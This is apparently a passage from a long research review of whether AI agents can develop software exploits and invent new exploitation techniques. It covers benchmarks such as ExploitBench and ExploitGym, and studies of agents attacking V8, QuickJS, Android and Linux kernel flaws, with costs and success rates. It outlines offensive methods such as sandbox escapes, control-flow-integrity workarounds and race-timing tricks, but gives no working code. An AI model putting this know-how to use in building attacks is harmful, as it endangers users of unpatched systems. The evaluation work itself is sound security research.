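These proofs may all combine known mathematics in unfamiliar ways, and in Boden's terms many of them could be combination or exploration. But the same is true of most human proofs, and experts had failed for decades to find some of these combinations. If a model can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis by recombination, then being limited to recombination is not much of a limit, and it would be surprising if the model could not, in principle, find a new way around a memory defence.

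### Do exploits resemble proofs?

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A model that excels at proofs might therefore do much worse in a field where success has no exact definition.

Writing an exploit for a test machine is a verifiable task, because the exploit either gains the intended access or doesn't. In this respect, the task is more like recovering a HAWK key than like the AES result. Choosing a target and deciding which methods deserve a general name are open-ended, but an attacker doesn't need to name methods.

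Unlike a correct proof, which holds everywhere, an exploit that works on a test machine may fail on a real one with different software or settings, as Kettle warned about attacks on web servers. Testing on several realistic configurations helps, but it takes longer than running a proof checker.

Feedback on half-formed ideas may be easier to get in exploit development than in mathematics. Researchers who control the test machine can inspect its memory after each attempt, and they can often switch off some of its mitigations. An agent can then test whether an idea gets past one mitigation before it knows how to get past the others. In the invented example of ten steps, this reduces the number of attempts needed from ten billion to about 100. A technique whose parts have no observable effect until all of them are in place would still be hard to find, for people as well as models.

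Another weakness of verifiers is that they accept an exploit whether it uses a known technique or a new one. An agent that can succeed with a published technique therefore has no reason to look for anything else. But if defenders have blocked every published technique on a target, a working exploit must contain either a new technique or an unusual flaw that the defences miss. So the closer defenders come to blocking all published techniques, as the first premise of the bottleneck argument says they have, the more useful a pass-or-fail check becomes for finding new ones.

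The argument that models are limited because they lack experts' unwritten knowledge looks weaker after HAWK. Lattice experts have plenty of intuition they never publish, and neither the model nor its supervisor had trained alongside them. Exploit developers may share less than mathematicians do, so the comparison isn't exact, but an agent that can experiment has another way to learn what those developers know.

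The strongest remaining objection is that a model may lack information about its target. HAWK's designers published everything an attacker could want to know about it, and anyone can read the source code of V8 or the Linux kernel, but much of an iPhone's software and hardware is closed. An agent can recover some of the missing detail by taking the software apart and probing the device, as human attackers do, but this is slow, and it is hard to tell why an attempt on a locked-down phone failed. How much this limits a model depends on who is using it. Apple's own attack team has the source code and test devices, and a spyware company that has studied iPhones for years has some of the same knowledge.

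## How far do models get with published techniques?

In May 2026, two research groups released benchmarks that measure how well models use published techniques, by giving them known vulnerabilities and asking for working exploits. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the best models were close to full marks on many older security tests, which made it hard to see how much those models differed.

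### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far nine models could get in exploiting 41 V8 vulnerabilities that had already been fixed. For each one, the model received the source code from just before the fix, the fix itself, a short description of the flaw, and ordinary tools for building and debugging V8, but no exploit. It had 300 turns, each with some thinking and one action. V8 ran with its production defences on, including the V8 sandbox.

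Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead grade 16 abilities in five tiers:

- reaching the flawed code (two abilities)
- triggering the flaw, for example with an input that crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one (three)
- building primitives inside the V8 sandbox, such as reading and writing memory there (four)
- reaching outside the V8 sandbox, by finding out where things are in memory or by reading and writing anywhere (five)
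- taking control of the program, and finally running code of the attacker's choice (two)

A program checks each ability, so no person or AI model has to judge. To test a read primitive, for instance, the program hides a random number in memory, and the exploit has to return it. The program repeats the tests three times with memory arranged differently, and the exploit has to pass every time. Each model had three runs at each bug, and the table gives the number of bugs on which the model showed at least one ability of the given kind in any run.

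| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the V8 sandbox | Ability outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
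| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was the only one of the nine models that was not available to the public. The other eight nearly always stalled at or before the V8 sandbox. Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox on 35 bugs but escaped it on only 21, so it failed on more bugs there than at any other step. Lee and Brumley's counts therefore suggest that it faced a comparable boundary, though they conclude that it did not.

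Running code here means taking over the V8 process, which in a browser is roughly like controlling one tab. An attacker would still have to escape the sandbox around the whole process, so none of the 18 successes is a complete exploit chain against Chrome.

### Eighteen or twenty-one?

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post from Anthropic, put Mythos Preview's total at 21 of 41. They combined results from both of Lee and Brumley's test conditions, which gave the model six runs at each bug instead of three. In the second condition, the benchmark software sent automatic reminders to submit partial work, to wrap up when turns were running low, or to carry on after stopping early. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs in that condition. If the two sources used the same runs, the model succeeded on 13 bugs in both conditions, on five only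 without reminders and on three only with them.

All nine models were tested under the main condition, so its figure of 18 is better for comparing them. The figure of 21 better indicates what a patient attacker could get from the model.

Some secondary accounts get these numbers wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* attributes all 21 to the runs with reminders, but the paper reports 16 for those runs. Bugcrowd, a company Brumley is affiliated with, claims that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time, but in the paper it did so on at most two bugs. It built primitives *inside* the V8 sandbox on about half the bugs when it had reminders or used OpenAI's own agent software, so Bugcrowd may have mixed up the two results.

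The sources also disagree about who did the testing. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits but wasn't involved in the measurements. This probably doesn't affect the scores much, because a program does the grading, but the paper should have been clearer.

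### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on many more vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, for a total of 898. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. To prove success, it must retrieve a random secret that only such code can read. An AI judge then reads the attempt to check that the model exploited the intended flaw and not an easier one.

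Each model had one two-hour attempt per vulnerability, and the mitigations were off in the main test. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 on 120, and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15.

Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in another 69 tasks by exploiting a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few cases it gave up on the intended flaw and searched for others elsewhere in the program. These results don't count towards the scores, and finding another flaw of a known kind is not inventing a technique, but it would still be useful to an attacker.

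Two hours was also too short for the best model, Mythos Preview, which was still adding successes well after the second hour in a separate test with a six-hour limit. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes.

### Turning the mitigations on

For every success, Wang and colleagues then reran the task with standard mitigations on. All three kinds of target had address randomization. The ordinary programs also had a check for overflows on the stack, V8 had its sandbox, and the kernel blocked ordinary users from a feature that exposes more of its code to attack.

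| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| The other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With mitigations that have been standard for years turned on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18%, and the four weakest models kept none. So these mitigations still stop most AI-written exploits, at least within two hours.

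The design makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. The second run left out the 741 tasks that Mythos Preview had failed without mitigations. The model might have solved a few of these on another try, so 45 is a minimum for the full set. A model that succeeds once can also fail the next time by chance, and the paper has no matching two-hour repeat with the mitigations off, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the mitigations.

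How the surviving exploits worked matters more for the bottleneck argument. In ordinary programs, models got around address randomization by changing only part of a stored address and guessing a few bits. They escaped the V8 sandbox by routes that Wang and colleagues call "known", citing two descriptions published in 2024. In the kernel, they either altered stored settings, a data-only method for which the paper cites a 2016 exploit, or used an address leak already in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

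These methods all recombine known techniques. But Wang and colleagues offer them as examples and don't report comparing each of the 69 surviving exploits with earlier work. If one of the exploits contained something new, they could easily have missed it.

### Why the weaker models failed

The eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested, from six companies, almost never got past the V8 sandbox. If the study had included only these models, a believer in the human bottleneck could have presented the results as proof.

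In ExploitGym, models used published techniques to escape the V8 sandbox on versions from the same period. A skilled person with the same literature could have got further than the eight public models did. At least on those versions, the eight models failed at applying known techniques rather than at inventing new ones.

Other details support this. Failed runs in ExploitBench ended with very different numbers of turns left, so the models weren't simply running out of turns. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early because they had decided the flaw wasn't exploitable. The reminders in ExploitBench contained no technical help, but GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the V8 sandbox on 22 bugs with them and 13 without. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 with reminders, but connection failures also ended many more of its runs. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own agent software, it completed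 the one exploit it had nearly finished in the main condition, again without being given a new technique.

The kind of bug also mattered. Public models did best on flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of WebAssembly data for another. Lee and Brumley explain that the path from such a flaw to a first primitive is short and documented. The models did much worse on flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine code, where attackers must reason about several translation stages and their timing. This fits the idea that weaker models depend on good documentation. But Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds of flaw, so more skill made up for thinner documentation.

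Some of the weaker models may never have learned about the published escapes. An attacker could fix that gap in knowledge by pasting the article into the prompt. Neither benchmark gave models a description of a V8 sandbox escape. Doing so would have been easy and informative, because a model that still failed would clearly lack skill.

Both benchmarks also test each flaw in the version of V8 that contained it, and an escape that worked there may not work in an up-to-date Chrome. The scores measure what models can do where a published technique still works, but not how many such places are left.

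### Recalling exploits

Another possible explanation for the successes is that the models remembered finished exploits from their training data. Lee and Brumley don't say how many of the 41 bugs they tested had public exploits. At least one did, since Cheng and colleagues mention public exploits for it that worked only some of the time. At least one other apparently had none for ordinary PC processors, because Bugcrowd credits Mythos Preview with the first such exploit.

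ExploitGym also mixes kernel tasks from two sources. Some come from Google's kernelCTF programme, where each entry has a working exploit and a detailed explanation. Others come from an automated bug-finding service that provides only an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues do not report successes separately for the two sources. They argue that most tasks have no widely available solution, and their judge is supposed to reject an attempt that reproduces a known public exploit.

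Lee and Brumley accept that models could in principle have recalled public exploits, but point to their randomized tests, which defeated 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. These tests don't rule out recall, because a well-written exploit works out the addresses as it runs, so a model could reproduce a public one and still pass.

The transcripts are better evidence. In them, Lee and Brumley saw models read the fix, work out which assumption had failed, and build primitives from there, using general techniques learned in training much as a human researcher would. They don't claim that this happened every time.

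Bugs first reported after a model's training data ended avoid most of the problem. Wang and colleagues describe one V8 flaw, reported in October 2025, that GPT-5.4 could not have read about. The model started with a five-line test that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal one. It worked out what triggered the flaw, found a variation that read memory it shouldn't, turned that into a general read primitive and eventually took control. The individual steps were familiar, but nobody had supplied the sequence for this flaw. GPT-5.4 failed when the mitigations were turned back on.

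Anthropic ran a similar check on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues selected 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the tested models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation. Smart contracts have little in common with a hardened browser, but the result shows that the model can write an exploit it hasn't seen.

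### Scores since the spring

All of these results are from models available in spring 2026. Later ones do considerably better, although the published scores take some decoding.

The security company FireCompass quotes a table from Anthropic that gives Claude Mythos 5, released in June, 78% on ExploitBench, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are almost certainly the average share of the benchmark's 16 abilities that a model achieves per run, since The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, which is 34%. Mythos 5's score is therefore about 12.5 abilities per run, while Mythos Preview scored 62% at best. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* page describes the score as the fraction of challenges in which the model "captures the target", which would mean a jump from 18 bugs to about 32, but this description seems to be mistaken.

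This average of 12.5 implies that Mythos 5 got out of the V8 sandbox in at least half of its runs. A run that stays inside can earn at most nine abilities, and a run that gets out can earn at most 16. If a share p of the runs got out, the average can't be higher than 9(1 − p) + 16p, which reaches 12.5 only if p is at least 0.5. A few months earlier, the best public models had hardly managed to get out at all.

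Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. So 78% is probably a low estimate for the current version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards, so a score for Fable would mostly measure the safeguards. FireCompass notes that the earlier Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks when its safeguards blocked them.

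The best later scores on ExploitGym are OpenAI's. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized security version, and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. In November, GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). These scores aren't directly comparable with the original results from Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks, or 13.4%, about half of what OpenAI reports for the same model. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts.

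If OpenAI kept its method the same, its best score rose by about nine percentage points between June and November, which is real progress at exploiting known flaws. The rise may be weak evidence of progress against defences, because ExploitGym's standard setting turns mitigations off.

Less famous developers are also catching up. A promotional article, 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), reports that a Chinese security model built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 211 ExploitGym tasks, or 24.3%. Since 211 is only 23.5% of 898 tasks, the developers probably used a slightly smaller set. Even allowing for some exaggeration, the model's score would be close to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

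Recall is a bigger worry with these later scores because Lee and Brumley published their test environments and the transcripts of the public models, and anything on the internet can end up in training data. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the security firm Endor Labs tested Fable 5.2 on a different task, fixing flaws, and threw out 63 solutions because the model had recalled the original programmers' fix.

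A result from outside the benchmarks avoids this objection. OpenAI says that its researchers used Daybreak Red, its restricted service for security work, to find two previously unknown V8 flaws that together allow an escape from the V8 sandbox. Nobody could have recalled these flaws from a published exploit. But V8's developers had already warned about escapes of this sort, so this one needn't have involved a new technique.

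### What skill buys, and what the scores leave open

Skilled use of published techniques is already cheap. Mythos Preview's runs in the main ExploitBench condition cost about $204 each. Three runs on each of 41 bugs cost roughly $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each bug on which the model ran its own code. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who exploits one of these bugs in a deployed version of V8. When the model escaped the V8 sandbox, it took about two hours on average.

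An attacker with a model like this could have an exploit the same afternoon a fix comes out, long before many users have installed the fix. The approach also scales. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI reports that its automated system found and validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary Linux user take over the machine, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or under $1,300 each.

But neither benchmark can show whether a model is able to invent techniques. Their checks accept known techniques as readily as new ones, so a model could succeed a thousand times without inventing any. Failures don't show that a model is unable to invent, because some of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, and in other cases the model refused the task or ran out of time.

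One of Mythos Preview's ExploitBench successes used a plan that Lee and another expert had earlier dismissed as too complex, and the grader scored it like any other success.

The choice of targets is also a problem. Neither benchmark includes an iPhone, and ExploitGym also leaves out Android and Windows. The V8 tests come closest to requiring an unpublished technique, but they use old versions for which published escapes may exist. A benchmark for invention would need software versions on which experts had confirmed that every published technique fails, and flaws in them that somebody had already exploited with a secret method. Without that known solution, a failure could mean either that the model couldn't invent a technique or that the flaw can't be exploited.

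## Have models produced exploitation techniques that nobody had published?

In 2026, people who knew the literature judged the novelty of AI-written exploits for four targets: a small JavaScript interpreter, Chrome's V8, Android and the Linux kernel. For each target, they reported at least one method they had not seen in published work. These methods seem to vary widely in how novel they are, and they also vary widely in how well outsiders can check them.

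### QuickJS

Heelan ran the earliest of these experiments in January 2026, on the QuickJS interpreter. An agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown flaw in it. Heelan then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit the flaw in six scenarios. These differed in which mitigations were on, what the exploit could assume about memory, and what it had to achieve, such as starting another program or writing a file. Each run could use up to 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 four, in most cases within an hour.

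The agents had no public exploit to copy. They studied the source code, debugged, and used trial and error to work out how to turn the flaw into primitives for reading and changing memory. After that they mostly relied on known gaps in the mitigations, so nearly all of the 40-odd exploits rank low on the novelty scale.

Only the exploit for the hardest scenario might involve a new technique. It had to write a chosen text to a chosen file. The target had address randomization, non-executable memory, fine-grained control-flow integrity and a shadow stack, which is a protected second copy of the return addresses that the processor compares with the ordinary ones. The shadow stack stops return-oriented programming, which depends on false return addresses. A sandbox kept the exploit from launching another program to write the file, and Heelan had removed the interpreter's own functions for handling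 files. Writing a file takes several function calls in a row, so the agent needed a way to chain them without return-oriented programming.

GPT-5.2 chained seven calls through a mechanism that the standard C library uses when a program exits. This solution was new to Heelan, though perhaps not to professionals and competition players. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the agents that ran alongside it.

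The goal of calling library functions one after another dates from around 2000, and only the method of achieving it may be new. But the method is more than a replacement for one step if it does what return-oriented programming does on a machine where return-oriented programming fails. It would probably work with other flaws too, since the C library is not specific to QuickJS. The experiment involved only one flaw, though, so the solution falls somewhere between a variant and a transferable technique.

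Heelan was more interested in what the experiment implied about cost, and predicts that the number of exploits an attacker can develop will soon depend on how many tokens they can buy, not how many hackers they employ. For this to happen, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which takes a place to experiment, suitable tools, and enough ability to learn from each result. It must also have an accurate, fast and automatic way to verify solutions. Exploit development meets both conditions, and the attacker can also do the whole search on their own machine. An attacker moving through a live company network can't search this way, because one wrong step may get them thrown out.

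An agent that can search and check its results can find an unpublished method in the same way as a published one, though it may need more attempts. In Heelan's tests, the models kept solving harder tasks as spending increased, and the budget ran out before they stopped finding solutions. It is uncertain how far this extends, because QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the cost of finding an unpublished method may rise much faster than the size of the program.

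### A plan that two experts had dismissed

One of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench dates from 2023, and people had already published exploits for it that worked only some of the time. Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. The improvement matters because an attacker often gets only one attempt, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and buyers of exploits care about reliability.

Seunghyun Lee, who created the benchmark with David Brumley, recognized the method. Lee had discussed the same plan privately with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the flaw, and they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee said that the model carried out the plan flawlessly and that no public information about the technique existed.

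One interpretation is that the model surpassed two experts in persistent, precise execution but not in coming up with ideas. The experts had already thought of the plan, apparently without much trouble, but lacked a reason to believe that the work would pay off.

But nobody gave the model the plan. If Lee is right about the public record, the model had to arrive at it independently, as the experts had. In Boden's terms, the plan was psychologically creative (new to the model) but not historically creative (new to everyone), and only the first kind matters to the argument for a human bottleneck.

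The case resembles Kettle's test with an unpublished method, although nobody designed it as a test. It avoids the main weakness of Kettle's version because the model received the same standard instructions as for the other 40 flaws, and nobody who knew the answer had shaped the question. Its own weakness is that Lee recognized a match afterwards, whereas Kettle chose the method in advance. The model also had access to the fix and may have learned the published exploits in training, and improving on those is a smaller step than starting from nothing.

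The model probably did both, and the execution was probably harder. The result is a new exploit for one vulnerability. It would become a technique if someone used the same plan on other flaws.

Lee's story also suggests that people have given up on many ideas without publishing them. Something similar happened in the HAWK project, where one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before another revived it. Nobody knows how many plans exploit developers have abandoned. If there are many, a model that does more tedious work than people will can keep producing exploits that look inventive when compared only with published ones.

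### Android

In the most informative case, a study released in November 2026, Shehada and Qian of the University of California, Riverside, tested whether AI agents could turn public Linux kernel fixes into working attacks on Android phones. Android uses the Linux kernel, and Linux developers publish their fixes long before most phones receive them.

An ordinary Android app has far fewer ways to interact with the kernel than a user account on a Linux computer. Many published kernel techniques rely on features that Android denies to apps, so they fail there even when the flaw is the same. Android is therefore a better place to look for new techniques than an ordinary Linux computer, where a model can usually succeed with published ones.

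The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Automated screening narrowed 10,301 kernel flaws disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026 to 152 that seemed likely to affect Android. The agents triggered 38 of these from an ordinary app and turned 17 into complete exploits. They had the fix, the source code, a virtual phone to experiment on and a budget of $1,250 for each flaw, but no web search. Their instructions described the goal and the tools but gave no advice on methods.

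To count, an exploit had to take over a fresh virtual phone that had its production defences on and that the agent could not otherwise reach, then retrieve a secret from it. A separate AI reviewer then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw. The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. The project spent $1,692 per exploit, including screening and all failures. Shehada and Qian also had the agent adapt nine of the exploits to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

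People had published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws. The agents, which could not look them up, exploited seven of the ten. They made some progress on each of the other three before running out of money. In one of those attempts, the app took control of the virtual phone but damaged the kernel too badly to finish. Since people had already exploited these flaws, the failures reflect limited skill or too small a budget. Shehada and Qian suspect that the agents did not know some of the methods for winning a race, which means making two operations overlap within a tiny window.

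Overall, 16 of the 21 failed runs hit their spending limit, and in the other five the agent concluded that there was no way to take over the phone. This fits Heelan's view that budget is often the constraint. Shehada and Qian expect that larger budgets would have produced more exploits.

A phone owner has little protection against these attacks even if the model invents nothing. Fixes that reached the Pixel phones during the study took a median of 181 days. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, which are supposed to list what phone makers need to fix.

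### Five methods that may be new

Shehada and Qian compared the code of all 17 exploits with earlier work on kernel exploitation. Most of the techniques were already known. The agents filled memory with network data, reused memory that the kernel had just released, and edited the records that define a program's permissions. Ten exploits built an arbitrary write, and three succeeded without any way to read the kernel's memory.

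They also identified five methods they consider new. Two are overall strategies for taking control of the phone, and three are techniques for managing memory or timing during the attack.

| What the method does | What it replaces or improves on | Exploits that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off Android's access rules first, then uses debugging tools to learn where things are in memory | Finding a leaked address before doing anything else | 5 |
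| Satisfies control-flow integrity by swapping a permission check for another kernel function of the same type that says yes | Bypassing the check on jumps, or editing a program's privileges directly | 1 |
| Keeps the attacker's data in kernel memory by means of unfinished network messages | A published method that used the same kind of message but restricted the first few bytes | 1 |
| Keeps the attacker's data in kernel memory by making file operations wait for one another | A 2023 method that also stalled the kernel through the file system, at a different point | 1 |
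| Detects from timing whether a race succeeded | Reading a warning in the kernel's log, which apps are not allowed to see | 1 |

Turning off the access rules first is the strongest candidate for a transferable technique. It worked for five different vulnerabilities with the defences on, and it changes the order of the attack instead of replacing one component with another. The agents received no hints about it, and the paper describes it in enough detail for others to look for earlier versions. The technique could still be new even though it depends on older work. In the example that Shehada and Qian describe, the agent could make the initial change only by using a way around Android's address randomization that was published in 2025.

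Five runs arrived at this strategy without access to one another's work. Android's restrictions may leave so few other options that any capable agent would find it, or something in the model's training data may have suggested it. The study's design provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

The swapped permission check is harder to classify as new or known. It relies on the old principle that a check on jumps will always permit some wrong destinations if it compares only the types of functions. The new part is finding a destination that gives an attacker full control of the phone with a single write. The technique should work with any flaw that allows an arbitrary write, on kernels built the same way, but only one exploit used it.

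The three memory and timing techniques look more like variants or improvements. Making file operations wait does the same job as the 2023 method through a different part of the kernel. The network messages improve slightly on their predecessor by removing a restriction on what data the attacker can store. Attackers have for decades used timing to learn hidden information, and applying it to race conditions is a small extension. Vela might still have given some of them Google's bonus for novel Linux techniques.

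In all five cases, an agent found a way around an obstacle. The agents could not look up memory addresses beforehand, jump wherever they liked, stall the kernel in the usual ways or read its log, and the published message technique gave them too little control. According to the bottleneck argument, a model should get stuck at obstacles like these, but the agents did not. However, these obstacles were much weaker than those on the newest iPhones, and the defences that Shehada and Qian list do not include memory tagging.

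The flaws may have been exploitable without the new methods. Someone had already published an exploit, demonstrated on a Pixel 10 Pro, for the flaw that the AI exploited using timing. If the timing method is as new as it seems, the earlier exploit did not use it. The AI's timing exploit also worked in only one of ten repeat trials on fresh virtual phones, while the exploits that used the other methods described in detail worked in nine or ten.

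The agent that made file operations wait would have done better to use network messages, which Shehada and Qian say could have replaced its method perfectly. It did not find this alternative, although another copy of the same model did. Each run took place in a sealed environment, so the agents could not share discoveries as people do by publishing them. The experimenters chose this setup, and it does not reflect a limit of the model. An attacker could let later runs use earlier discoveries by keeping notes.

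### When a component goes missing

The study also contains unusually direct evidence about variants, which matter to the premise that defenders eventually block every published technique.

Shehada and Qian asked the agent to adapt each of the 17 exploits to two other kernel builds, one from the same line of development and one from a neighbouring line. All 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 within the same line and $33 for the neighbouring one. Many of the exploits needed only updated memory locations, and two worked with little or no change to the attack code.

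About seven of the 17 needed much more extensive changes. One exploit relied on a feature that the older kernel did not have, so the agent built a substitute from several other kernel components. Another could no longer use an entire part of the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, so the agent redesigned its method for writing to memory. That exploit cost $838, the most of the 34. These are variants in the strict sense, because the agent changed the parts but kept the general approach.

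Nobody had designed the differences between these kernels as defences. A developer who wants to stop a technique can remove every component that could make it work, as V8's developers did with raw pointers, so that an attacker has no substitute. But defenders often block one component at a time, usually the one used in the latest published exploit. That approach seems very unlikely to work against a model that can find a replacement for a few hundred dollars or less.

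### Ten techniques in 948 exploits

In January, Heelan asked AI companies to use billions of tokens on real, hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many exploits they produced, even if there were none. OpenAI came close to doing this for Linux on 4 November 2026, when it described the run that exploited 948 flaws for $1.2 million.

According to Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, the system's scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth examining, and analyst agents searched them for suspicious logic. Triage agents then tried to trigger each suspected flaw on a virtual machine and confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities. Exploit agents tried to use these to take over a machine with modern defences, including address randomization and a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary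 program's memory. They succeeded with 55% of the confirmed flaws, and the system also drafted fixes.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that each exploited flaw cost roughly $1,280. That is less than the $1,692 per exploit in the Android study, even though OpenAI's agents had to find the flaws themselves and the Android agents started from published fixes. The two costs can't be compared precisely, because an app on a phone has a harder task than a user on a Linux machine. OpenAI's agents also used a newer model, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI announced the day after the study in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

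OpenAI says that the model used at least ten previously unknown techniques, according to a report by the news site Axios that Slashdot quotes. OpenAI had people check the vulnerabilities and their fixes before it reported the flaws to Linux's maintainers, but the review, as Axios describes it, does not show how anyone established that the techniques were new.

OpenAI did not release technical details of the ten techniques, as Shehada and Qian note. Withholding them makes sense while machines still lack the fixes, since anyone could apply a general technique to the flaws that remain. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether all ten use new kernel objects to do an old job or whether one is as general as turning off Android's access rules first.

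The Android study makes the claim much more plausible. An older OpenAI model, working on a close relative of the same kernel, produced methods that two outside researchers described in print and judged to be new. A newer model, specialized in security and with more than 40 times the budget, probably produced some too.

The rates are very different, however. Shehada and Qian found five new methods in 17 Android exploits, or about one in every three or four. OpenAI counted at least ten in 948 Linux exploits, or about one in 95.

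Android's restrictions probably explain part of the gap, since published methods usually work on an ordinary Linux machine and agents there have less need for new ones. Differences in scrutiny may explain more of it. Two specialists can read 17 exploits closely, but reading 948 that way would take months, and a new trick in the middle of a successful exploit is easy to overlook. OpenAI may also have used a stricter standard than the Android study, one that would exclude some of the five. The figure of "at least ten" is consistent with all three explanations.

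Even if the entire $1.2 million is counted as the cost of the ten new techniques, they cost at most $120,000 each. In 2013 Microsoft paid Forshaw $100,000 for one technique. The prices are not directly comparable, because Microsoft was paying for a way past the defences of a hardened system, and OpenAI's ten may be more modest. OpenAI's money also bought 948 exploits and the proposed fixes, and the run was meant to find flaws to fix, not new techniques. A system built to find techniques might do so much more cheaply, or good ones might turn out to be rare.

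### Where the cases fall on the scale

| Target | Methods reported as new | Exploits they came from | Who judged | What others can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickJS | 1 | More than 40 | Heelan | The exploit and an explanation of it |
| V8 | 1 | A few that the benchmark's creators studied closely | Lee | A published analysis |
| Android | 5 | 17 | Shehada and Qian | Descriptions with the closest earlier work |
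| Linux | At least 10 | 948 | OpenAI | No technical details |

Models can produce variants of published techniques. The adaptation experiments show this, since the agents repeatedly rebuilt exploits using the components available in a different kernel. Defenders could stop AI by blocking published techniques only if they blocked the variants as well.

There is also good evidence, though less of it, that models have produced transferable techniques. The technique of turning off Android's access rules first meets every part of the standard, as far as two specialists could tell. The QuickJS solution and the swapped permission check would probably meet it too if someone showed that they work with a second flaw. OpenAI's ten presumably include more such techniques. A method similar to any one of these could appear in some obscure write-up, and Heelan half expects that this is true of the QuickJS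 solution. It is less plausible that this is true of all of them, especially as several deal with restrictions specific to Android.

None of these techniques is nearly as important as return-oriented programming, which applied to programs on at least six families of processors. Each of the new ones applies to a single kernel or software library. Models have therefore not matched the best human work, but they are much closer to what people usually do, because most human techniques are also narrow and few exploit developers ever invent a broad one.

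None of the four cases amounts to a new attack class. Each began with a flaw in one program, and success meant gaining control of that program or the machine it ran on. An agent working on such a task has no reason to check whether dozens of other products share a mistaken assumption, and finding out would not count toward success. So the fact that these experiments produced no new attack classes is weak evidence that models cannot discover them. The one candidate so far, Kettle's shared-parser confusion, came from a system that Kettle had built to look for new ideas about web servers.

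## Can the search for new techniques be automated, and what do people still add?

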